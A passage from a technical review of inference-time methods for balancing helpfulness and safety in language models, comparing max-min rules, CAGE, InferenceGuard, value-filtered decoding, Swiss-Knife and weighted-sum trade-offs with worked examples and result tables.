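It also did poorly in practice. Son and colleagues tried best-of-N, scoring each candidate by the lower of its two rewards, and had GPT-4o judge the results. The worst-case win rate fell from 53.5% with 2 candidates to 52.6% with 16, while the rate for equal weights rose from 54.2% to 57.0%. They attribute the decline to the harmlessness reward model, whose errors matter more as the method selects more strongly for its score.

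### Unlike scales and unattainable objectives

Adding a constant to one objective's scores doesn't change which reply a weighted sum with fixed weights chooses, but it can change which objective counts as worst, and so which reply a max-min rule chooses. Suppose the safety model scored every reply to the lock question 1 point lower. A would then score 1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, B 0.4 and −0.6, and C 0 and 0. Both versions of the max-min rule would now always choose C, though the replies are the same. As with LARA's cost models, training on comparisons could have produced either set of scores. Max-min removes the need to choose weights, but it requires deciding which level of helpfulness is as good as a given level of safety.

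Son and colleagues normalise the UltraFeedback rewards, which makes their ranges more alike, but it is still a judgement whether equal normalised scores mean that the objectives are equally well served. *Swiss-Knife* instead compares candidates in pairs, which cancels any constant a reward model adds to its scores.

An objective that no reply can satisfy causes a different problem. Suppose a third score, for humour, is −1 for every answer to the lock question. The exact solution then puts all the weight on humour. Since the humour score is the same for every reply, the tilted distribution equals the base model's, and helpfulness and safety have no effect. If one reply were very slightly funnier, that difference alone would steer the choice.

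Son and colleagues come closest to addressing this with λ, since a low setting keeps the weights nearly equal. The test with ten values is also somewhat reassuring, because RMOD still outperformed equal weights with the difficult value included. But neither rules out a bad outcome on a particular prompt, and a low λ gives up much of the protection the rule is meant to provide.

Optimizing the lowest score can even be a poor way to raise it. *APPA* (2026) compares ways of combining the rewards of different groups of people during training. Training on the minimum reward gave the groups fairly equal results, but the worst-served group did consistently worse than with weights that adapt during training, and average alignment was also lower. The study covers groups and retraining rather than objectives during generation, but it shows that results can become more equal by getting worse for everyone.

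### Objectives that bid for influence

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* also uses a game, but one that limits how far any objective can dominate. Its method, CAGE, adapts a 1986 model by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston in which several parties pay one agent to act in their interests. CAGE replaces the parties with objectives and the agent with the language model. The user supplies a weight w_j for each objective.

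For each of the 50 most likely next tokens v, objective j has a score r_j(v) and makes an offer y_j(v), which must lie between zero and w_j r_j(v). The model's response to the combined offers is the tilted distribution

q(v) ∝ π(v) exp(Σ_j y_j(v)/τ)

where τ plays the part of β. The payoff to objective j is

Σ_v q(v) [w_j r_j(v) − y_j(v)]

which is the value it gets from the chosen token minus what it pays. Raising an offer makes the token likelier but leaves less to gain from it. At equilibrium, no objective can increase its payoff by changing only its own offers. The total payment must also at least cover the KL penalty, or the base model stays as it is. To find the equilibrium, the program computes each objective's best offers against the others' latest ones and repeats until the offers barely change. It does this afresh at every token.

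Suppose the base model gives two tokens equal probability. Helpfulness scores the first token 1 and the second 0, and safety does the reverse. Safety has twice the weight of helpfulness, and τ is 0.1, as in the paper's experiments. Adding the weighted scores would leave the first token with a probability of 0.005%. In the game's equilibrium, the helpfulness player offers 0.89 for the first token and the safety player offers 1.10 for the second, which gives the first token a probability of 11%. The safety player could offer up to 2, but by going above 1.10 it would give up more than it gained from the extra probability. The weaker objective therefore keeps some influence, although the game isn't designed to equalize scores.

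The paper describes the equilibrium as the distribution that maximises the user's weighted sum minus two penalties, one for KL divergence and one for making any token much rarer than the base model would. The exact formula is doubtful because its proof treats a term that varies with q as constant, and because the formula gives 25% instead of 11% in the two-token example.

In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness with the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca, CAGE had a hypervolume of 261, compared with 114 for MOD, 111 for GenARM and 103 for PARM. Hypervolume measures the area of outcomes that a method's Pareto front dominates, so larger is better. CAGE used the same reward models as GenARM, which suggests that the gain came from how it combined them. With humour as a third objective and another base model, CAGE improved only slightly on GenARM overall, from 7.17 to 7.26. It did better when helpfulness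 was one of the two objectives in conflict, and worse when harmlessness conflicted with humour. Solving the game at every token raised the time per prompt from 22 seconds to 67.

CAGE still requires the user to choose the weights, the difficulty that motivated RMOD. Any objective given a weight of zero, including safety, has no influence on the game.

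## Setting hard limits

When safety is one weighted score among several, a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh any amount of harm. Those who favour hard limits reject this tradeoff for serious harms. They would first remove every reply below a fixed level of safety, then use the other objectives to choose among the rest.

In the lock example, a safety floor of 0.3 removes A. With the helpfulness weight and β both at 1, B and C share the probability in the ratio 0.3 × exp(0.4) to 0.2, which gives B 69% and C 31%. Changes to the other scores cannot restore A. If a new reward model doubled every helpfulness score, B would rise to 77% and A would stay at zero.

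Replacing the floor with a safety weight of 2.5 raises helpfulness from 0.28 to 0.37 and leaves average safety almost the same (0.58, compared with 0.59), but the extra helpfulness comes from giving 27% of users the full answer. The floor is worth the lost helpfulness when a single full answer can do serious damage. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of extracting that answer, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of extracting it at least once.

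### InferenceGuard: a budget for every reply

LARA's budget limits an average over many prompts and replies. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each reply a budget of its own. Their method, InferenceGuard, uses a cost model that can score unfinished text. As the reply grows, the program tracks how much of the budget d is left:

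z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ, starting from z_0 = d

Here z_t is the balance at step t, c_t is the safety cost of that step, and γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count slightly less. The experiments set γ to 0.999. Without the discount, a reply with a budget of 10 and successive costs of 3, 4 and 5 has balances of 7, 3 and −2, so the third cost exhausts the budget.

The balance becomes part of the state, the information used to choose the next token. While the balance is positive, the program minimises the task cost, which is the helpfulness score with its sign reversed. Once the balance is zero or less, the task cost becomes infinite. Any policy that risks exhausting the balance therefore has an infinite expected cost, so the program needs no separate constraint or multiplier. In practice, the program uses a large number, n, instead of infinity.

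Such a penalty has no effect until the budget runs out, when it is too late to take back the tokens that used it up. Ji and colleagues found that, for this reason, tracking the remaining budget did not help methods that commit to one token at a time, such as ARGS. InferenceGuard instead uses beam search, drawing 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeping the best quarter and extending those.

InferenceGuard can use a critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters, to evaluate continuations. The critic predicts whether the finished reply will stay within budget and what its task cost will be. Its inputs are the balance and the base model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five replies from the base model to each training prompt. A continuation receives the penalty n if its predicted chance of staying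 within budget is 50% or lower, and the predicted task cost otherwise. When every continuation fails, the program draws a second set, blocking the tokens that the first set used at the same positions.

### The theorem of almost-sure safety

Ji and colleagues prove that the best policy for the penalised problem stays within budget with probability one. It also has the lowest expected task cost of any policy that does so.

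The theorem assumes that safety costs are never negative, so spent budget cannot be recovered, and that the hidden states and the balance contain everything that determines the costs and the next state. For any finite n, the penalised task cost must be bounded, measurable, non-negative and lower semi-continuous, meaning its value at a point is never above the limit of nearby values. The probabilities of the next state must change continuously with the current state. An optimal policy must also exist whose expected cost is finite even when the penalty is infinite.

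The result depends mostly on this last assumption. Any positive probability of overspending would make the policy's expected cost infinite, because the penalty is infinite, so a policy with finite expected cost overspends with probability zero. But this assumes that some policy can answer within budget. The theorem also applies to an ideal policy, which the program only approximates with a finite penalty, a limited number of candidates and a learned critic. Finally, the penalty as defined breaks the continuity condition when the balance is exactly zero, though applying it only below zero would fix that.

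### How InferenceGuard performed

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The February 2025 version reports tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with 3,400 test prompts. The base models were Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. A reply counted as safe if its total cost was at most 10.

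Ji and colleagues adapted existing methods in two ways for comparison. One version subtracts the safety cost from the reward at a fixed weight of 5, and the other uses InferenceGuard's running balance. In the table, best-of-N uses 200 candidates and beam search uses 128.

| Method | Alpaca: safe | Alpaca: reward | Beaver: safe | Beaver: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
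| Best-of-N, fixed weight | 54.2% | 5.25 | 85.8% | 6.61 |
| Best-of-N, running balance | 60.1% | 7.51 | 97.8% | 9.01 |
| Beam search, fixed weight | 50.2% | 6.58 | 87.4% | 8.63 |
| Beam search, running balance | 58.9% | 8.29 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
| ARGS, fixed weight | 75.8% | 3.21 | 81.0% | 2.26 |
| ARGS, cost model only | 81.6% | 0.19 | 98.4% | 0.01 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
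| InferenceGuard, with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

The running balance produced more safe replies and higher rewards than the fixed weight in both best-of-N and beam search. The average costs suggest safety compensation, in which very safe replies offset unsafe ones. In beam search with Alpaca, the fixed weight had a lower average cost than the running balance (−1.02 versus 0.64), yet it produced fewer safe replies. The comparison would have been fairer if Ji and colleagues had calculated the fixed weight from a budget, as LARA does.

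InferenceGuard without the critic resembles beam search with the running balance, but it raised Alpaca's share of safe responses from 58.9% to 88.1%. Most of that improvement seems to come from the second draw, in which the program avoids tokens that have just failed. Adding the critic raised the share by only three percentage points. ARGS reached fairly high safety rates by giving very short, nearly worthless answers. RE-Control, which adjusts hidden states during generation, barely changed either model's safety.

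At its best, InferenceGuard kept Alpaca within the limit on 91.04% of prompts, leaving about one in eleven over it. Even if Beaver had no failures in 3,400 prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could be nearly 0.1%. The cost model that steered the replies also scored them, so the test cannot reveal harms that the model misses. The model's average costs were often negative, which violates the theorem's first assumption. Unless the program prevents it, a harmless passage could therefore restore budget that a harmful one had used up. InferenceGuard with the critic took 71 seconds per reply on Alpaca, compared with 1.1 seconds for the unsteered model.

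### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues apply a limit that takes much less computation to check. They label every finished reply as safe or unsafe, so the value V of an unfinished reply is the probability that the base model will complete it safely. Their filter removes each candidate token that would bring V below a threshold c, then rescales the probabilities of the rest. The result is the closest distribution to the base model, in KL divergence, among those that give the removed tokens zero probability.

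The program draws up to 40 tokens from the base model and keeps the first that passes. This gives an exact sample from the filtered distribution without checking the whole vocabulary. If all 40 fail, the program uses the one with the highest estimated value.

Suppose that in the lock example A counts as unsafe, and B and C as safe. After the opening that A and B share, the base model produces B three times in eight, so V is 0.375. If c is 0.3, the filter allows the opening but later blocks the continuation towards A, so the model produces B 80% of the time and C 20%. If c is 0.4, the filter blocks the opening, and the model always refuses. The filter rules out B, a safe reply, because most replies that begin the same way are unsafe.

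Einbinder and colleagues call such a change to a reply that would have been safe an unnecessary intervention, and they bound how often it can happen. Let p be the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely. For V to fall below c, the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, must rise from (1 − p)/p to more than (1 − c)/c. Among replies that do end safely, these odds form a martingale, which means that the expected next value always equals the current one, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative martingale has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. For a single prompt, this gives

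P(V ever falls below c, given a safe ending) ≤ [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p]

If the base model is safe 90% of the time, a threshold of 0.3 disturbs at most 4.8% of safe replies. For the lock question, the base model is safe half the time (p = 0.5), so the bound at a threshold of c = 0.4 is 67%. The threshold actually disturbs 60% of safe replies, because B makes up 60% of them.

The bound requires exact values, but in practice a small network estimates them from hidden states. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set c using a calibration set of safe replies from the base model. They record the lowest estimated value in each reply and choose the highest c that would disturb at most a share α of the replies, with a small correction for the size of the set. With 860 safe replies and α at 5%, at most 42 may have a lowest estimated value below c. If new safe replies come from the same distribution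 as the calibration set, the probability of disturbing one is then at most α, on average over calibration sets.

This guarantee limits how often the filter intervenes on safe replies, but it doesn't limit how many unsafe replies get through. It holds even for a useless estimator. For example, if an estimator gave every text a value of 0.7, the threshold would also be 0.7, and the filter would let every reply through, including the unsafe ones.

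### What the filter costs and how it handles noise

The next table shows the filter's results on HH-RLHF, a dataset of prompts on helpfulness and harmlessness. Without the filter, 84% of replies were harmless.

| Permitted needless interventions, α | Harmless | Helpful | Left unchanged | Used the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% |
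| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% |

At α = 5%, the filter changed about 17% of replies. At most about 4% of all replies could have been safe ones changed needlessly, so the filter must have altered most of the replies that were going to be unsafe. The share of harmless replies still did not improve, so changing a token is evidently not enough to make a reply safe. Reducing unsafe replies from 16% to 4% required allowing the filter to change up to 65% of safe ones.

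Helpfulness fell by 7 points over the same range, but this overstates the loss to ordinary users. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was instructed to count compliance with a criminal request as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful, so some of the decline comes from refusals that a safety filter is supposed to cause.

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS, using the same value estimates for all four. CARDS accepts or rejects each candidate token with a probability that depends on its value. On HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, another set of prompts, the filter balanced safety and helpfulness at least as well as the others, but on PKU-SafeRLHF it had no advantage. Its clearest benefit was staying closer to the base model, since the other three changed every reply. It was also fast, generating 69 tokens per second at α = 5% and 45 at α = 85%.

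A hard threshold should also be less sensitive to errors in the estimates, because an error matters only if it moves a value across c, whereas a soft penalty changes with every error. Einbinder and colleagues prove that when estimates are off by up to η, exponential weighting of strength λ can shift at most tanh(λη/2) of the probability at a given token. For η = 0.1 and λ = 10, this bound is 46%. A hard threshold can shift more than this if many tokens have values close to c.

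To test this, they added random noise to the value estimates. The noise levels in the table are multiples of the estimates' usual spread, and the other columns show the share of harmless replies.

| Dataset | Method | No noise | Noise equal to spread | Twice the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Filter | 93.5% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Controlled Decoding | 90.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Filter | 93.5% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
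| PKU-SafeRLHF | Controlled Decoding | 79.5% | 82.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | Filter | 92.5% | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| BeaverTails | Controlled Decoding | 88.5% | 90.0% | 87.0% |

The filter did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level, counting two smaller noise levels and the tests without noise. This is weak evidence that it is more robust to noise. The largest gap, 14 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, came without noise, and noise equal to the spread reduced it to 2.5 points. Einbinder and colleagues also ran Controlled Decoding at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting they used for it in any experiment. At that strength, by their formula, errors of 0.1 can shift at most 1% of the probability at each token. The test mostly compares a strong filter with a weak penalty that was barely sensitive to noise.

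### Errors near the limit

When an error pushes a score across the threshold, a hard limit fails more abruptly than a soft penalty. The table shows what happens in the lock example when the safety model misjudges one reply.

| Safety rule | Error | A, full answer | B, partial answer | C, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0.3 | None | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| Floor of 0.3 | A scored at 0.35 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
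| Floor of 0.3 | B scored at 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Weight of 2.5 | None | 27% | 24% | 49% |
| Weight of 2.5 | A scored at 0.35 | 47% | 18% | 35% |
| Weight of 2.5 | B scored at 0.25 | 29% | 18% | 53% |

Overrating A makes the floor useless, because a reply that passes the floor gets no penalty. Underrating B makes the model refuse every time. The weight of 2.5 works less well than the floor when the scores are right, but with it the same errors change the model's output much less. A developer can use both, with a floor for the worst replies and a penalty for the rest.

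Errors of this size are realistic. In tests of value-filtered decoding, the estimated probabilities of a safe ending differed from the observed rates by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. On BeaverTails, with a cutoff of 0.5, estimates based on the first quarter of a reply identified only 53% of the replies that ended unsafely. The labels matched the researchers' judgement on 256 of 280 examples.

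The filter sometimes made a reply worse. When a user asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested studying their history instead. The filter changed the reply partway through the refusal, and the new version explained what the cocktails consist of. The filter worked better when a user wanted to open all the fire hydrants in town. The base model warned against doing so without permission and then gave a step-by-step guide, whereas the filtered reply advised against it.

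### When no option passes

A filter can also reject every token. With exact values, this could happen only at the first token. The value of any text is the average of the values one token later, and an average of at least c must include at least one value of at least c. At least one acceptable token would therefore follow each accepted one. Estimated values do not guarantee this, and a program that tries a limited number of tokens can miss the acceptable ones. If the acceptable tokens have a combined probability of 5%, 40 draws miss them all 13% of the time.

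If no candidate meets the limit, both methods continue the reply anyway. Value-filtered decoding takes the best token that failed, and InferenceGuard continues with its second set of candidates even if all of them are over budget. In the HH-RLHF test, raising α from 65% to 85% increased the share of replies that used the fallback from 9.5% to 68% but did not make more replies harmless. Trying 80 candidates instead of 40 did not reduce fallback use. Einbinder and colleagues advise against such a high α.

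Backtracking may work better than continuing to generate, since the mistake often lies several tokens earlier. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues use a guard model to monitor the text during generation and roll it back when it looks unsafe. A stricter option is to discard the draft and return a fixed refusal. This would preserve the limit, but with the most aggressive filter on HH-RLHF, it would have replaced about two-thirds of all replies.

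## Whether the weights do what they say

Setting three equal weights does not generally give each objective a third of the influence over the reply, because the scale of the scores also affects how much influence each objective has. A user may also prefer a trade-off that no weights can produce, because of the shape of the Pareto front.

### Influence is weight times spread

When a program ranks candidates by the weighted sum Σ w_k r_k, only the differences between candidates matter. For each objective k, let m_k be the candidates' average score and s_k the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around that average. Each score is then

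r_k(y) = m_k + s_k u_k(y)

where u_k is a standardised score with an average of 0 and a spread of 1. The weighted sum becomes

Σ w_k s_k u_k(y) + Σ w_k m_k

The second part is the same for every candidate, so it cannot change the ranking. An objective's influence is therefore its weight times its spread, w_k s_k, as *Swiss-Knife* proves. If the candidates barely differ in honesty, honesty has little influence whatever weight the user gives it.

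The same problem occurs when training other kinds of model. In speech synthesis, *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) found that without normalisation, the reward with the larger spread improved faster than the other. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combined a preference score for images with a yes-or-no checklist and found their relative weight extremely hard to tune. Once each reward was normalised separately, training on both improved faithfulness to the prompt more than training on faithfulness alone.

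*Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) lists the weaknesses of several ways to put scores on a common scale. Adding the candidates' ranks on each objective ignores how far apart the scores are. Rescaling each objective's scores to run from 0 to 1 lets a single outlier push the rest close together. *SCORE* (2025) adds that scores with the same range can still have very different distributions. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation avoids this, but it often relies on statistics collected beforehand, which may not suit new prompts. *DARC* (2026) and *Swiss-Knife* compute these statistics from the current candidates instead.

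Standardising the scores across candidates makes the weights comparable but discards the size of the differences. With two candidates, the standardised scores are always +1 and −1, whether the candidates differ in safety by 0.9 or by 0.001. If the less safe candidate is the more helpful one, equal weights produce a tie in both cases. The safest candidate also gets a high safety score even when all the candidates are dangerous. The weights therefore set each objective's relative influence on the ranking, but no longer fix how much harm a given gain in helpfulness can outweigh.

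### How Swiss-Knife works

In Swiss-Knife, a 3-billion-parameter model generates seven candidates for the next step of a reply. A 7-billion-parameter model scores them using three small add-ons trained separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A candidate's score on an objective depends on how much more likely its tokens become when that objective's add-on is active. The program standardises each objective's scores across the seven candidates, multiplies them by the user's weights and adds the results for each candidate.

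The program then compares the candidates in pairs. The probability that one beats another is Φ(Δ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Δ is the difference between the two candidates and s grows with the estimated uncertainty of their scores. Half of Δ comes from the weighted totals and half from the smaller model's scores for how natural each candidate is. The program updates the candidates' ratings over five rounds of comparisons, as in a chess tournament, then draws the winner at random, favouring candidates with high ratings and high totals.

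In a separate test on 125 prompts about harmlessness, toxicity was 0.047 with this kind of comparison and 0.089 with all-or-nothing comparisons. Shuffling the uncertainty estimates among the candidates made almost no difference, so the estimates carried little information about which scores were wrong. The pairwise step also does not change what the weights mean. If all candidates are equally uncertain and equally natural, comparing their totals in pairs gives the same order as ranking them by total.

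The main test used 120 prompts, 40 for each objective, at seven weightings. Three weightings each put all the weight on one objective, three split it between two, and one gave each objective a third. A 32-billion-parameter model judged the replies. The balanced score in the table is the harmonic mean of the other three scores, which is low if any of them is low.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Balanced score | Tokens per second |
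|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 | 2.13 |
| Unsteered 7B model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 24.5 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 | – |
| Merged parameters | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 | – |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 | 4.05 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 | 8.08 |

Swiss-Knife had the highest balanced score at every weighting. Changing the weights adds no overhead and swapping an add-on takes 0.05 milliseconds, but generation is more than eleven times slower than with the unsteered model. Some of the lead may also come from the smaller model that writes all of Swiss-Knife's text, but the table has no row for that model alone.

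### What normalisation changed

The median standard deviation of the raw scores within a batch was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and only 0.0008 for honesty. Without normalisation, equal weights would have given these objectives about 52%, 39% and 9% of the influence. To give each objective a third, a user would have had to measure these spreads and set weights of about 12%, 16% and 72%.

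When the researchers removed normalisation and repeated the test on half the prompts, the balanced score fell by 0.217. Honesty fell by 0.246 and quality by 0.196, while safety hardly changed. *Swiss-Knife* presents this as the predicted result of suppressing the honesty add-on.

The results at individual weightings suggest that the drop has another cause. When all the weight is on one objective, a difference in scale between objectives cannot matter. Yet the system without normalisation did just as badly there, with an average balanced score of 0.585, the same as at the mixed weightings. With all the weight on honesty, its honesty score was only 0.396. Normalisation also keeps the tournament ratings on the same scale as the weighted totals, and without it the ratings counted 524 times as much in the final draw. In the pairwise comparisons, raw score differences of a few thousandths were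 probably too small to matter much against the preference for natural text. An objective's spread does affect its influence, as the arithmetic shows, but the drop of 0.217 does not measure the harm from that effect alone because, as the researchers acknowledge, the test removed normalisation everywhere at once.

### Why the weights still steered weakly

Even with normalisation, the requested weights had little visible effect. The correlation between the weight on an objective and the score achieved on it was 0.21, which is not statistically significant with 21 points. Swiss-Knife scored lower for honesty with all the weight on honesty (0.649) than with the weight split between helpfulness and harmlessness (0.694). Its balanced score varied by 0.028 across the seven weightings, about as much as that of the unsteered model (0.030), which ignores the weights.

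Randomness in the final draw is a likely reason. The program divides the candidates' standardised scores by a temperature of 8 before drawing. If the seven candidates are evenly spaced and their ratings and totals agree, the best one is drawn only 23% of the time, compared with 14% if the draw ignored the scores. A search for the best settings on helpfulness alone had found a temperature of 1.69, at which the best candidate would be drawn more than half the time, but the researchers averaged the settings for the three objectives instead. The judge was also unreliable on some measures. Its helpfulness ratings from two rounds of rating output from the same configuration had a correlation of only 0.27.

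Merging the parameters of the three specialised models gave the user much more control. With all the weight on helpfulness, the merged model scored 0.714 for quality and 0.910 for safety. With all the weight on harmlessness, it scored 0.408 for quality and 0.998 for safety. *Swiss-Knife* treats this as one objective dominating the model, but a user who asks only for harmlessness has requested something close to that.

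### Why MOD refused so often

MOD refused 66.6% of the prompts in this test, compared with 29.9% for the unsteered model and 27.5% for Swiss-Knife. Changing the weights barely affected MOD either; its quality stayed between 0.326 and 0.363 throughout.

In the original tests, the weights had clear effects. When Shi and colleagues raised the coding model's weight from 0.33 to 0.57 and then 0.75, the coding score rose from 22.0 to 35.4 and then 45.1. They always took the most likely token, whereas the later test sampled at random. They also mostly measured success with reward models and benchmarks instead of a language model's judgement.

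These differences do not explain the refusals. With all the weight on helpfulness, MOD's formula and parameter merging both reduce to the helpfulness model. Both methods used the same sampling settings, so they should have performed alike. Yet MOD scored 0.363 for quality and merging scored 0.714, which suggests a fault in how MOD was run. The listed settings for MOD include a β of 0.1, which does not appear in its formula for models trained with a KL penalty, but it is unknown whether this had any effect. The 66.6% is therefore weak evidence against MOD itself.

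### Trade-offs that no weights select

Normalisation changes what a given weight means, but not which replies can rank first. In the lock example, the partial answer B (0.4 on both objectives) beats the full answer A only if the safety weight is more than 1.5 times the helpfulness weight. It beats the refusal C only if the helpfulness weight is more than 1.5 times the safety weight. No non-negative weights meet both conditions, so B can never rank first, even though it is on the Pareto front. If B scored 0.6 on both objectives, it would rank first whenever the larger weight was less than 1.5 times the smaller.

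Sampling barely helps, because the base model produces B 30% of the time and no non-negative weights, at any β, raise that above 31%. Making A rare requires a safety weight of about 6.5, which also turns nearly every reply into a refusal.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the general pattern geometrically. If every reply is plotted with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other, each choice of weights sets the slope of a straight line, and the reply with the highest weighted sum is the last one the line touches as it moves outwards. The line never touches a reply in a hollow between two others last, so no choice of weights can select it. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that where the whole front curves inwards, the weights can select only the replies at its two ends.

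Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* for simple networks that learn several tasks but lack the capacity to do them all perfectly. Weighted sums missed some of the best solutions, especially those that balanced the tasks. It is much less clear how often weighted sums miss the best replies to real prompts.

Other rules can select B. Tchebycheff scalarisation measures how far a reply falls short of the best score on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by that objective's weight, and picks the reply whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for A and C and 0.3 for B. The rule selects B at any safety weight between 0.375 and 0.625. Gu and colleagues treat a preference as a direction in the space of scores and train on replies that lie near both that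 direction and the Pareto front. In the lock example, equal preferences give the line where helpfulness equals safety, which passes through B.

### Randomising between replies

Defenders of weighted sums can answer that a system need not give the same reply every time. By choosing at random between two outputs, it can achieve any average score between theirs, which fills in the hollows in the trade-off curve. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, cite a proof that weighted sums find every Pareto-optimal policy (a policy is a rule for choosing outputs) when policies may be random, and show that this fails when policies must be deterministic.

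A simple way to mix policies is to pick one of several fixed policies at random and then follow it, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that with K objectives, a mixture of at most K fixed policies is enough, even when the user's preferences are not a weighted sum.

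A coin toss between A and C has a better average than B, so weighted sums lose nothing on average by not selecting B. Tchebycheff scalarisation would also select the coin toss if it were applied to averages. But each user would get either A or C, not the average of the two.

Without a KL penalty, a user also can't choose weights that select a particular mixture of A and C, such as one with 70% refusals. At equal weights, every mixture has the same total, and the slightest change makes A or C win outright. This kind of weakness leads Qiu and colleagues to favour Tchebycheff scalarisation, even for random policies.

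### Covering the front evenly

A KL penalty removes the ties. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that each weighting then has a single best policy and that every Pareto-optimal trade-off can be reached with some weighting, provided the penalty counts as part of each objective. The trade-off then changes smoothly with the weight, but at a very uneven rate. The table shows the lock example with β at 0.1 and weights that sum to 1.

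| Safety weight | A, full answer | C, refusal | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 0% | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 88% | 5% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 25% | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 22% | 65% | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 1% | 97% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

About 60% of the change in expected safety occurs as the weight goes from 0.4 to 0.6. Someone who tested only weights of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 would conclude that the system has only two settings.

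Jiang and colleagues measure how fast the expected scores move along the front as the weight w on the first objective changes. When the model makes a single choice among replies, the speed is

v(w) = (1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂)

where Var is the variance, under the steered distribution, of the difference between a reply's two scores. The front therefore moves fastest where the model is undecided between replies that favour different objectives. Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the distance travelled, and dividing by the total length gives Φ(w), the fraction of the front covered so far (unrelated to the normal distribution in Swiss-Knife). To place N + 1 points evenly, SURF uses the weights

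w_n = Φ⁻¹(n/N), for n = 0, 1, …, N

For five points in the lock example, the safety weights are 0, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61 and 1.

For a real model, nobody knows Φ in advance. SURF starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a model for a while at each one, and measures the distances between neighbouring results. It uses the distances to estimate Φ, moves the weights accordingly, and repeats. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the error in the estimate of Φ shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/N².

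SURF was tested on a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for faithfulness. Compared with evenly spaced weights given the same amount of training, SURF reduced the variation in the gaps between neighbouring points, relative to the average gap, from 0.65 to 0.30 and raised hypervolume from 3.76 to 4.03. The largest gap was 2.9 times the smallest with SURF and 5.9 times with even weights, but the SURF ratio is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5.4. In a simple simulated task that trades the value of treasure against travel time, the ratio fell from 17.2 to 1.5.

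These are training experiments, but the procedure should take less computation during generation, where trying a new weight requires only new replies. It would also make the user's control easier to understand, because a user could ask for a point halfway along the front and the program would find the weight. The halfway point would still depend on the units, since doubling every helpfulness score would change the distances.

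### How developers and users choose weights

The most common method is grid search, in which a developer tries many combinations of weights and keeps the best. Hu and colleagues describe it as typical in multi-task learning. With weights in steps of 0.1, three objectives give 66 combinations and five give 1,001. Shi and colleagues used a coarse grid for their mixture of coding, safety and general-quality models, and tried three combinations from it without careful selection. A search also needs a measure of which result is best, so the developer still has to judge the trade-offs when choosing that measure.

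Users can instead state their preferences directly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, trained a single model to follow a direction given in its prompt, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. They contrast this with SteerLM, an earlier method in which users name target scores. A target of 10 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity may be impossible for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. Giving a direction avoids impossible requests, but users find out what they will get only by trying it.

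Adaptive schemes change the rewards during training, and Lu and colleagues offer two. The first, for when the user supplies weights, multiplies the whole reward by 0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔH), where ΔH is the hypervolume that the latest version of the model adds to the front. This gives a larger reward for progress without changing the balance between objectives. The second, for when the user supplies no weights, shifts weight towards the objectives whose training signal contributes most to overall improvement.

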